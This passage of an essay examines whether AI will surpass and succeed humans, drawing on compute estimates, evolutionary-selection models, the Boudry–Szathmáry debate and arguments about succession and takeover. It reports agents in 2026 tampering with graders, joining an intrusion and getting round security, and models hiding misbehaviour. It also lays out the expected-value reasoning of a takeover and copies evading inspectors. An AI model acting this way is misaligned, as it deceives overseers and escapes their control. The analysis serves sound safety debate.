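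The later dates also assume that growth can continue, and limited electricity makes this doubtful at the high end. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) reports that data centres of all kinds already use about 1.5% of the world's electricity. A 21,000-fold increase in AI computing would need more electricity than the world produces unless chips became more than a hundred times as efficient. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the high-end crossing would move to about 2050, but the low-end one would still come by early 2028.

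### Equal computation is not equal thought

The crossing date is a poor guide to when machines will out-think anyone. Computers matched the operations of a single brain years ago, which is much easier than matching eight billion. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, could perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second. That is above the top of his range for a brain, yet Fugaku could not do a person's job. A $10,000 chip of the same period could perform 10^14 operations a second, which is within the range.

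Fugaku lacked the right software. In modern AI, software comes mostly from training, in which a system adjusts itself using a vast number of examples. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to label one picture but needed about 10^19, a billion times as many, to learn how. Hardware that can run a mind may therefore not be enough to train one, and researchers may not know what to train it on.

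A computer simulating a brain can run out of memory before it runs out of processing power. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he could not store the strengths of all its synapses, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Storing that much data today would take the fast memory of about 125,000 H100s. Chips also sit idle while data arrives, so their real output falls short of the peak figures used in the table above.

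These points are all reasons to expect machine thought after the crossing date, but it could also come before. Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough for a machine that worked roughly as the brain does. A machine might do the same jobs with less computation, much as a pocket calculator multiplies with a tiny fraction of the hardware that a person uses. A machine that only had to write contracts also wouldn't need to do much of the brain's work, such as keeping the body upright and breathing.

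### Energy, heat and data

People often object that brains do with 20 watts what takes computers a power station. Whether brains use less energy per operation depends on where they fall in Carlsmith's range. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, matching one brain's computing would take about 430 watts if the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or 21 times what the brain uses. It would take 43 kilowatts at 10^17, but only about 4 watts at 10^13, in which case the machine is already more efficient than the brain.

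Comparing whole tasks avoids this uncertainty. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in 108 seconds. Few people could write a page-long answer to a question in under two minutes, so the chatbot probably uses less energy for this sort of work, at least when its answer is good enough. AI agents that work through long tasks use substantially more.

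Brains need far less energy to learn than machines do. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years, as much as an average American household uses in four months. By Ostrovsky's comparison, the final training run of Grok 4, a model released in 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans does in a year. But a model needs to be trained only once, and its makers can then copy it onto as many chips as they own, whereas every child has to start again. Inefficiency alone would not stop machines from surpassing people if their owners were willing to pay for the electricity.

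A shortage of electricity could stop machines' progress, or at least slow it. Less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to its chips, and cooling takes a significant share of the rest. Ostrovsky writes that if present trends continue, training a leading model could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7. Companies could get round this by linking several data centres with optical fibre. The country's AI data centres might together demand 100 gigawatts by then, compared with the 120 that all of American industry averaged in 2025. Ostrovsky thinks the power will probably be found, since energy costs little compared with the chips. But growth of this kind cannot go on for many decades, so any prediction that relies on it would have to come true before the growth ends.

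Data may run short as well. Today's language models already learn from a significant share of the text on the internet. They need trillions of words, while a thirteen-year-old can converse well after encountering perhaps a hundred million, so brains evidently learn much more from each example. One remedy is for machines to make their own data. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself, without studying any human games. This works well in Go because the rules determine who has won. It is harder to see how a machine could practise diplomacy against itself, because no comparable rules determine whether a treaty is good.

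### Whether thought is computation at all

So far the comparison has assumed that a computer with enough power and the right program could do whatever a brain does. Carlsmith assumes this too, so his numbers cannot support it. The physicist Roger Penrose denies the assumption. His argument, which he first set out at length in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite) and rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, then there is a true statement about numbers that it cannot prove.

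Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is the running of some program. A program is a set of mechanical rules, so there is a true statement that it cannot prove. Penrose argues that the mathematician can still study the program, construct the statement and see that it is true. She has then done something the program cannot do, so her reasoning was not that program. Since the argument works for any program, Penrose concludes that her understanding cannot be computation of any kind.

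Most logicians and computer scientists who have examined the argument reject it, usually because they dispute the claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. She can know this only if she knows that the program is consistent. She may be confident that a short list of axioms is consistent, but she would have no way to check a program as complicated as a human brain. She can prove that if the program is consistent, then the statement is true, but the program can prove that too. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a program that faithfully described a real one might well contain contradictions, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to it.

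Penrose's argument requires the brain to use some physical process that no computer could imitate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process involves quantum states inside microtubules, the tiny protein tubes that help give cells their shape. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that in a warm brain such states would break down within about a tenth of a trillionth of a second, far too quickly to affect a neuron's firing. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the assumptions behind that figure. Even if Penrose were right, his argument would apply only to machines that compute, and engineers might one day build other devices that use the same unknown physics as the brain.

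Rees takes a position between the two. In the magazine Prospect, he writes that any process is in principle computable, but that computing something is different from having an insightful understanding of it. He imagines a machine that calculates the properties of millions of candidate materials and finds a recipe for one that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature. The machine would have achieved something worthy of a Nobel prize and behaved "as though it had insight and imagination". It is fair to ask whether it understood anything, but the material would work either way, and results are what matter in comparing how well machines and brains design, predict and plan.

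In the same essay, Rees suspects that some truths about nature are too complex for "unaided human brains" to grasp. But people have had aids to thought since the invention of writing, and a physicist with a supercomputer can already find out things that no brain could work out alone. To surpass people, a machine therefore has to out-think people who have machines to help them.

### Whether a mind needs a body

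Another objection holds that intelligence grows out of having a body and acting in the world. The history of brains gives this some support. Solé and Seoane discuss the "moving hypothesis", which says that brains evolved because animals began to move and explore, which made it useful to predict what lay ahead. On this view, a creature that never acts has nothing to apply intelligence to, though it may use a word like "hot" correctly without ever having been burned.

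The origin of brains does not settle what every mind must have, just as the origin of flight in feathered animals does not mean that aircraft need feathers. There is also some direct evidence against the strong version of the claim. Solé and Seoane report that when researchers trained artificial networks to recognise objects, single units came to respond like neurons in the human visual system. Other networks can predict people's brain activity as they process language. None of these networks had a body, though they learned from photographs and sentences produced by people who did. An opponent could reply that the networks borrowed those people's experience. That seems true, but borrowed experience was apparently enough to produce these results.

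A more modest version of the objection is harder to dismiss. People rarely write down some kinds of knowledge, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, and a machine may need to handle things to acquire it. But engineers can give a machine arms and sensors, so the objection is a reason to expect physical skills to come later than verbal ones, perhaps much later.

Solé and Seoane also ask whether artificial minds will resemble ours. They quote the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects AI to produce "artificial aliens" whose most valuable thoughts will be ones people cannot have. They are more impressed by how often evolution has found the same solutions, as with the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. If Kelly is right, machines could be far beyond us in some respects and remain behind a child in others, so Rees's picture of a single ladder, with bugs at the bottom, humans some way up and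 machines far above, is misleading.

### What machines do in 2026

AI's record so far looks more like Kelly's picture than like a ladder. Computers passed the best human players at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, but still couldn't do most of what a shop assistant does. The language models of the 2020s can do a much wider range of tasks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17% of new biology preprints (papers that scientists post before peer review) acknowledge help from them. This is nearly the share that acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The help could be anything from analysing data to tidying the English, so the figure shows that biologists find the models useful, but not that the models are better biologists.

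OpenAI's measurements of its own agents come closer to testing ability. People had to step in during more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded. That figure excludes the tasks the agents failed, so their rate of unaided success must be lower still. It also comes from the company that sells the agents. Needing help partway through a day's work is a serious weakness, however fast the agents are, and it means that people and agents together still get more done on such tasks than the agents would alone.

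The agents also work less efficiently than we do. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 typically used 3 to 33 times as many tokens on a software task as a person thinking in words would. But a machine can produce tokens faster and run many copies of itself at once, so it need not take longer to do the work.

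## Whether evolution favours machines

A machine that can out-think people will not necessarily multiply or gain power over them. Butler thought that selection for usefulness would drive the development of machines, and several recent writers also use evolution to explain why machines would spread and improve even if nobody wanted them to replace humanity. Rees, by contrast, expects machines to develop by design rather than by natural selection.

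### What natural selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must vary, their offspring must tend to resemble them, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't require genes or living tissue. In Avida, the software that researchers use most for experiments on digital evolution, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. According to *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform*, this gives them all they need to evolve: replication, heritable variation and differences in how fast each kind reproduces. Copying alone isn't enough. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* points out that the computer viruses of the 1980s spread from machine to machine but did not evolve.

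AI systems already meet the three conditions, at least loosely. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes families of models that reproduce through deployment and distillation (training a new model on the output of an older one), vary through training, and compete for computing power, money and attention. If customers like a model, its developer runs more copies of it and builds the next one along similar lines.

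People still control most of this copying. A company decides how many copies of its model run as long as it keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) private. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable chips can copy and alter the model.

Some biologists think human control rules out succession. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* recalls the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy saying that computers would evolve to succeed humans. It argues that computers can't do so unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. Evolution doesn't require that much independence. Maize has evolved a great deal under farmers' care, though it cannot spread its seeds without them. Independence is more plausible as a condition for taking over from humans.

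Since so many things meet Lewontin's conditions, it helps to have a more demanding test. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties of any system of AI agents:

- whether it can start new copies of itself
- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can rewrite them
- whether rewards, sales or survival favour some versions over others
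- whether it can reach the outside world through web browsers, cloud computers or robots

A chatbot that forgets every conversation and cannot start copies of itself has little chance of evolving on its own. An agent that rented servers, improved its own instructions and passed them to its copies would have all five properties.

### The principle that intelligence will improve

Dick's argument for a postbiological universe relies least on biology. Its first premise is that culture changes faster than bodies do. Its second is his Intelligence Principle, which Ćirković and Bradbury quote in full in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. According to the principle, cultures change mainly because people try to preserve and extend their knowledge and intelligence, and people will raise intelligence as far as it can go. If artificial intelligence can surpass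 anything a brain can reach, a long-lived civilisation will eventually improve it that far, and its leading intelligence will be artificial.

Dick assumes the principle, so it needs independent support. One possible reason to believe it is that people want more intelligence because it helps them get almost anything else they want. But they also want other things. Many societies spend less on schools than they could, and many forbid parents to edit their embryos.

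Competition is a better reason. A country or company that stops improving its machines may lose to one that continues, so improvement continues even if most people would rather stop. This reason doesn't apply if there are no rivals, or if the rivals can agree to stop and enforce the agreement. But Dick's argument covers thousands of years, and a ban would have to hold for all that time, everywhere somebody could build the machines.

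The principle also doesn't specify whose intelligence will improve. A civilisation could satisfy it by building ever better machines that continued to work for living people. Dick, like Rees, therefore needs a further premise to show that better machines would end up in charge.

### Competition and selfish AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks offers such a premise in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument has four steps:

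1. Natural selection acts on any population that varies, passes on its traits and reproduces at different rates.
2. AI systems form such a population, and companies and armies will compete by giving them more and more work.
3. Selection under competition often favours selfish traits.
4. The AI systems that spread will therefore tend to be selfish, and if they are also more capable than people, people may lose control of the future.

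*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for traits that expand the influence of AIs at humans' expense. One example is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent models that happen to be harder for humans to interpret. An AI can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything, and the people using it may be pleased with it.

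A small example shows how selection could spread such a trait. Suppose that 90 of every 100 copies of an AI system are cautious, and stop to ask before they take on more work, while the other 10 are pushy and do not ask. Customers slightly prefer the pushy version because it gets more done. Each cautious copy leaves one copy in the next generation, and each pushy copy leaves 1.1. After t generations, the ratio of pushy to cautious copies is

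(10/90) × 1.1^t

Pushy copies make up 22% of the population after 10 generations, just over half after 24 and 93% after 50. They take 12 years to reach a majority if a generation is a new release every six months, or a day if agents rewrite and copy themselves every hour.

The example assumes the 10% advantage, which is the hardest part to establish. Customers might prefer a system that asks first, and cautious systems would then spread by the same arithmetic. Many species, such as dogs, have also done well by being useful to another species. Hendrycks's second step seems fairly sound, but the third depends on what buyers of AI reward and whether they can tell what they are getting.

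### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* in the journal PNAS in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a "breeder" setting, in which people choose what counts as success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" setting, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

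Their first premise is that uncontrolled selection reliably produces cheats and parasites, even among very simple replicators. The ecologist Tom Ray's program Tierra is a good example. Ray filled part of a computer's memory with self-copying programs whose copies sometimes contained errors. The only pressure on them was to copy themselves quickly, so they became shorter. Some then lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts how other programs evolved to exploit these parasites, and how defences and eventually cooperation followed. Tierra therefore supports the premise that cheating needs no intelligence, but it also suggests that selection can produce cooperation as well as cheating.

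Their second premise is that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Farmers select for milk or wool, which doesn't affect whether they can keep the animals in a field. AI developers select for intelligence, and human control depends on people being cleverer than what they control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that evolving AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations.

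The third premise is that imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the example above, inspectors could stop the pushy version from spreading by deleting one in ten of its new copies, since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. But suppose a few pushy copies are good at hiding, so inspectors find only one in fifty of them. Hiding would bring no advantage without inspections, but with them, each hidden copy leaves 1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078 copies per generation, compared with 0.99 for other pushy copies. Starting from one for every 900 cautious copies, the hidden copies would outnumber the cautious ones after 91 generations.

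Müller and his colleagues' last premise is that AI development is moving from the breeder setting towards the ecosystem setting, through agents that improve themselves, assess their own results and deploy their own successors. They conclude that evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence, and any efficient replicator that shares our resources will eventually divert some that we need. Szathmáry warns that such AI could "replace or at least dominate humans". To prevent this, Müller and his colleagues propose "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction, which would be hard to achieve now that many companies have published their models' weights.

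### Domesticated or feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous, but he denies that it is close. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only if superintelligent AIs go feral and reproduce without human supervision. Boudry used this argument against Müller and his colleagues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and then in a PNAS commentary that July. He gives the fullest version in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

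Boudry mainly argues that people have domesticated AI. Companies, customers and regulators all press for systems that are helpful and obedient, sometimes to the point of flattery. The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Müller and his colleagues think it is a small step towards an ecosystem. In this case, Boudry seems right to reply that people still decide which agents have offspring, because the designers chose the programming problems used as tests.

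The published models are a harder case for Boudry, because nobody is in charge of all the copies. He compares the models' users to the thousands of farmers who bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He thinks breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one selfish type than a single breeder would be. That may be true where tastes differ, but nearly all users want AI that is cheap, capable and persistent, and selection could push every lineage in those directions.

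It is also doubtful that domestication means control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) write in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates them from other species. According to Human Progress, house cats are only partly domesticated even by Boudry's test of who controls reproduction. Published AI models may, like cats, be only partly domesticated.

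Boudry uses chess computers to argue that greater intelligence need not make AI harder to control. Programmers have selected these computers for ability for decades, and they are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose moves, while AI agents that use the internet have more opportunities to cause trouble. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 joined an intrusion into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. No blind selection had taken place, so AI can evidently cause this kind of trouble without it. That counts against Boudry's reassurance, but it also suggests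 that evolution isn't needed to explain the danger.

Boudry regards apparent deception by language models as a sort of role-play that the models learn from human writing. He adds that deception lowers a model's fitness, because developers retrain models that deceive. But retraining can backfire. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models that were strongly penalised for misbehaviour in their visible reasoning kept misbehaving but hid it.

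Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and that people may never stamp them out. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, and a feral AI that didn't need people would be a competitor. Boudry admits that humans exterminated several large animals in the last ice age, but replies that those animals had no clever allies, whereas we would have our obedient AIs.

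Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who wrote the PNAS paper, answered Boudry in July. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even careful breeding can go wrong, because breeders of a very complex system can test only its behaviour, and tests may miss a rare catastrophic failure. They point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, although they grant that this is not yet a consequence of evolution. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against grave or irreversible harm.

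In his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that AI breeders will see only behaviour, but notes that dog breeders managed without knowing any genetics. He objects that precaution also does harm, and blames it for opposition to nuclear power that left people breathing smoke from fossil fuels. Both sides would nevertheless ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. They still disagree, mostly about how close such agents are.

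Boudry also argues in his rejoinder that AI has no goals in the sense that animals do. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, develops a similar idea in more detail in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which traces values to the fact that living things must constantly rebuild themselves or die. A thirsty animal searches for water, but a river that is drying up does nothing to refill itself. Animals have also evolved internal substitutes for natural selection, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal. A language model has no such history. It produces text for other people's purposes and gets its goals from their requests, so in Heylighen's view it has no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

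This is a good reason not to read animal instincts into a chatbot, but it is a weaker answer to the evolutionary argument. A rabies virus spreads without wanting anything. If some AI agents behaved in ways that led to more copies of them, that behaviour would spread too, whether or not the agents had anything like a drive. Heylighen describes systems that people make and choose for their usefulness, and his account would apply less well to agents that had to earn their own computing time.

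### Self-designing AI in mathematics

Two mathematical models from 2026 make it possible to see which assumptions produce which results. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from Ronald Fisher's theorem of 1930. If offspring are exactly like their parents, average fitness changes in each generation by

variance of fitness / average fitness

Variance measures how much individuals differ and can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. In the example of cautious and pushy copies, average fitness starts at 1.01 with a variance of 0.0009, so the average rises by about 0.0009 in the first generation.

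The theorem fails when offspring differ enough from their parents, and AI systems that design their successors may produce something entirely new in one step. Harris therefore pictures evolution as a tree that branches forever, in which each point is a program with certain probabilities of designing various successors. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, which determines the program's fitness, but they do not control the designs. The tree has ample room to branch, because the number of different programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits, though nearly all of those programs would crash.

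Harris first proves that fitness need not rise in this model. A program might design a worse successor, which designs one worse still, and so on until fitness approaches zero. A lineage's long-run success depends on its growth over many generations, which is the product of each generation's average fitness. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 0.5 grows on average by a factor of only 1.41 per generation (the square root of 4 × 0.5), so it eventually loses to one that stays at 1.5. In the same way, a very fit program can lose if its descendants are unfit.

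To prove that fitness reaches its highest attainable value, Harris has to add two assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that starts a line of descendants just like itself. Locking preserves a good design once it turns up. The locking assumption is plausible for software, which is easy to copy exactly, but self-designing AIs might not choose to make locked copies.

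High fitness may still be bad for people. Suppose human judges allocate computing power by score, and deception adds a fixed amount to the score an AI earns for its real ability. An AI with 10 points of ability and 3 of deception then beats one with the same ability and no deception. Harris shows that selection in this case favours both ability and deception. He suggests basing reproduction on a well-defined computing task instead of human judgment. This would help only if the AIs could not tamper with the scoring, which OpenAI's agents tried to do. His model leaves out communication between AIs and does not let them adjust their designs in response to people or one another.

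### When selection favours AI that helps people

Lo and Zhao, both at MIT, ask when AI that benefits people would outcompete self-directed AI. In their model, each copy of an AI can either spend some of its resources on a service to humans, which counts as aligned, or spend everything on its own reproduction, which counts as self-directed. Serving humans helps an aligned lineage compete only if people reward that lineage in particular. Making people richer in general does not help it compete, because richer people can support all AI systems, including self-directed ones.

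Copies of an AI that share weights and infrastructure can all fail together, and people may then prefer to restore those that have served them well. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves 1.2 copies and an aligned one leaves 1. A shared failure happens every tenth generation, after which people restore 80% of aligned copies but only 10% of self-directed ones. The last column shows what happens if the AI becomes able to restore 70% of its self-directed copies itself.

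| Behaviour of the lineage | Size after ten generations, people do the restoring | Size after ten generations, AI can restore itself |
|---|---|---|
| always self-directed | 0.52 times the original | 3.61 times |
| aligned half the time | 1.06 times | 1.77 times |
| always aligned | 0.80 times | 0.80 times |

While the AI depends on people to restore it after a failure, the entirely aligned and entirely self-directed lineages both shrink, and only the mixed one grows. Alignment slows a lineage's growth in good times but helps it recover after a failure. Once the AI can restore itself, that help no longer makes up for the slower growth, and the entirely self-directed lineage outcompetes the others.

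Lo and Zhao prove general versions of these results. If people are too poor at telling aligned copies from self-directed ones, selection favours zero alignment, even when the AI cannot restore itself. If the AI's capacity to restore itself is too large compared with people's capacity to restore it, even perfect human judgment does not help. Selection can also erode both of the conditions that favour alignment. AI lineages may invest in restoring themselves, or become so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. People may stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefits.

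Partial alignment may also not be enough to prevent human extinction. In the model, people can die out even while selection keeps AI partly helpful, because the harm done by self-directed copies grows as AI becomes more abundant. If the AI can't restore itself, it shrinks along with the human population, which stops it from driving people to extinction. Butler's hope that machines would spare us because they need us holds in this limited form. If AI can grow without us, a larger human population leads to more alignment, which in turn increases the population, but a decline can also reinforce itself.

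Human penalties for selfish behaviour by AI work only within limits, because weak penalties do not deter it and very strong ones favour AI that fakes compliance or evades detection. Alignment imposed through restrictions erodes after people lift them, unless something continues to reward it. All these results come from a simple model that assumes self-directed AI causes harm. The model cannot be used to estimate the chance that humans die out, but in it the incentives change once AI no longer needs human help.

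### Design against selection

Rees and Livio expect machines to evolve without natural selection, and therefore without the aggression it produced in us. Ćirković and Bradbury similarly expect evolution to become intentional after the biological stage, and think inherited traits such as territoriality will then no longer matter. Hendrycks expects selection to continue and to shape what machines are like, as does the PNAS paper. These two views only partly conflict, because design and selection can operate at the same time.

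The Price equation, which Harris uses to derive Fisher's theorem, separates them. It says that the change in a population's average for any trait is the sum of two parts:

change in average = effect of selection + average change from parent to offspring

Design belongs in the second part. In the running example, selection raises the share of pushy copies from 10% to 10.89% in one generation. If engineers then retrain a tenth of the new pushy copies to be cautious, the share falls by 1.09 points to 9.80%, so the effect of design slightly exceeds that of selection. If they retrained only one in twenty, the share would still rise overall.

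Rees is right that machines can change much faster than animals because they need not wait for random mutations. But designed machines can still undergo selection. Every program in Harris's tree was deliberately designed, and selection still determines which designs become common. The designers may be subject to selection as well, since a company whose cautious products lose customers will have less money to design the next ones.

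Machines may therefore not be as free of aggression as some people hope. They won't inherit it through genes, but they could learn it from human writing, or develop something like it by competing for chips and electricity. Engineers already work against it, and could continue to for as long as they can recognise it and have the resources to remove it.

Rees's picture fits best if the machines do not compete with one another. If a single integrated intelligence ran the Earth, like the one he imagines for aliens, selection would have no rivals to act on, and the intelligence could change itself entirely by design. But selection might well have shaped the machines that came before it, including whichever one outlasted the rest.

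## Whether greater intelligence brings control

Selection could fill the world with AI systems that are good at spreading without putting any of them in charge. Rees's argument still needs a reason why machines that out-think people would also rule them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton offered one in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. Sutton won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He considers succession inevitable, for four reasons:

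1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton predicts succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans", so he would also be right if people with enhanced brains ended up running the world. His argument doesn't depend on today's language models, which he thinks are a dead end because they imitate what people say and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. Patel disagreed with him about language models but accepted all four steps of his argument.

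The claim about working out intelligence depends mostly on how brains compare with machines. The other three are claims about politics, motives and power.

### Who could stop, and where

Sutton is right that nobody speaks for humanity, but stopping AI would require agreement only from the people able to build it. In 2026, only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can train the most capable models.

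The more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. Suppose that each of ten developers has an independent 95% chance of holding back for a decade. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With a hundred developers, it drops to about 0.6%. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will be able to build a given system, so restraint will become harder to maintain. Under an enforced agreement, the developers' choices would no longer be independent, since each would hold back partly because the others did.

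Human level is also an odd place to stop, because machines do not reach it in every skill at once. By the time an AI could do the last few kinds of human work, it would probably be far better than people at many others. Patel gives the example of Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo was already better than any human when the company built AlphaZero, which beat AlphaGo. Even the companies that now want limits on superintelligence mostly discuss how far beyond people it should go. Sutton's third claim therefore seems sound unless governments enforce a limit, and whether they could depends largely on whether his first claim is true.

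### From intelligence to power

Rees's argument depends most on the claim that the most intelligent agents gain power. Intelligence leads to power only if agents want power, or need it for something else they want. Sutton favours John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. This makes the claim sound almost true by definition, because agents with more of that ability will tend to get more of what they want. But an AI whose goal was to keep people in charge would use its intelligence to keep them there.

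Humanity's record with other species is the usual evidence for Sutton's claim. The biologist Yinon Bar-On and his colleagues estimated in 2018 that humans and their livestock make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals on Earth. The survival of gorillas now depends much more on people than on gorillas. But individual intelligence only partly explains this power. Patel mentions the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who points out that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. People learn such skills from their elders, who inherited generations of small improvements.

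Machines could share what they learn much faster than people can, which makes the comparison with human power over other species more worrying. A skill that one copy of a program learns can be copied to a million others the same day. But humans have not gained control of everything less intelligent than themselves. They exterminated mammoths, but they have not exterminated rats and do not control bacteria.

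The most intelligent people rarely rule. A 2004 meta-analysis by the psychologists Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, so intelligence accounts for only about 7% of the variation in leadership. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not decide how it was used. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and some seventy colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender, but the petition made no difference.

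These cases show that intelligence is not enough to gain power, but they involve rather small differences in intelligence. Szilard was cleverer than most generals, but he could not copy himself, work without sleep or do the army's job as well as his own. A machine that could do all three would depend less on people's cooperation.

Law and ownership are further barriers. Courts do not treat AI systems as legal persons, so whatever an AI earns belongs to a person or a company. We can see how much this matters with an invented example. Suppose that AI systems beyond anyone's control hold 1% of the world's wealth and people hold 99%. The AI systems reinvest everything and their wealth grows by 10% a year, while people spend part of their returns and theirs grows by 5%. The two sides become equal after

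ln(99) / ln(1.10/1.05)

or about 99 years. If the AI systems' wealth grew by 20% a year, it would take 34 years. A small advantage can therefore produce dominance if machines can keep what they earn. If the law gives their earnings to human owners, the same growth makes those owners richer. But property rights have held up against clever people because police, judges and soldiers enforce them. If AI did that work, the rules would last only as long as the AI obeyed them.

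People could also build machines with a drive to serve them. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, gives the example of a baby, which has considerable control over its much more intelligent mother. Mothers evolved a strong urge to respond to crying. Engineers would have to give machines a comparable urge and make sure it survived every redesign, including those the machines carried out themselves.

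Sutton's claim therefore holds only if intelligent machines want control and can take it, or if people keep giving it to them.

### Seizure by misaligned systems

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. This can happen because developers train an AI by rewarding its behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to pass its tests may give identical answers during testing and behave differently afterwards.

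Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch you off. A misaligned AI that could plan far ahead might therefore behave well while it was weak, gain access to more systems and act once it expected to win. Suppose it values life under human control at 10, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. Attempting a takeover then has a higher expected value than cooperating once the chance of success exceeds 10%. Below that, the AI does better by cooperating, so years of good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

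The argument depends on the AI having a lasting goal that human control frustrates, and usually on many copies acting together. Sutton suggests that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn things and then absorb what they had learned, but the returning information could contain viruses or hidden goals that changed or destroyed the original. Machines might therefore find it hard to control their own copies, which would make a coordinated takeover harder but would not make the copies any safer for people.

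During 2026, AI agents at more than one company took unauthorised actions, including getting into other organisations' computers. One of OpenAI's internal models got round security measures to reach the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. These incidents are good evidence that capable agents will sometimes break limits people set, and that developers don't always notice at once. They are much weaker evidence that machines will seize power. The agents were mostly pursuing their immediate tasks, and the companies could still shut them down. To rule, machines would have to withstand attempts to shut them down and then keep themselves running, quite possibly without human workers.

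### Losing control gradually

Control could also pass to machines through gradual disempowerment, without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that once economies, states and cultures can function without people, each may gradually stop serving what people want, even if every individual AI does what its user asks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that such a loss of control would involve many agents and no single defining event. This would make it hard to say when anyone should have intervened.

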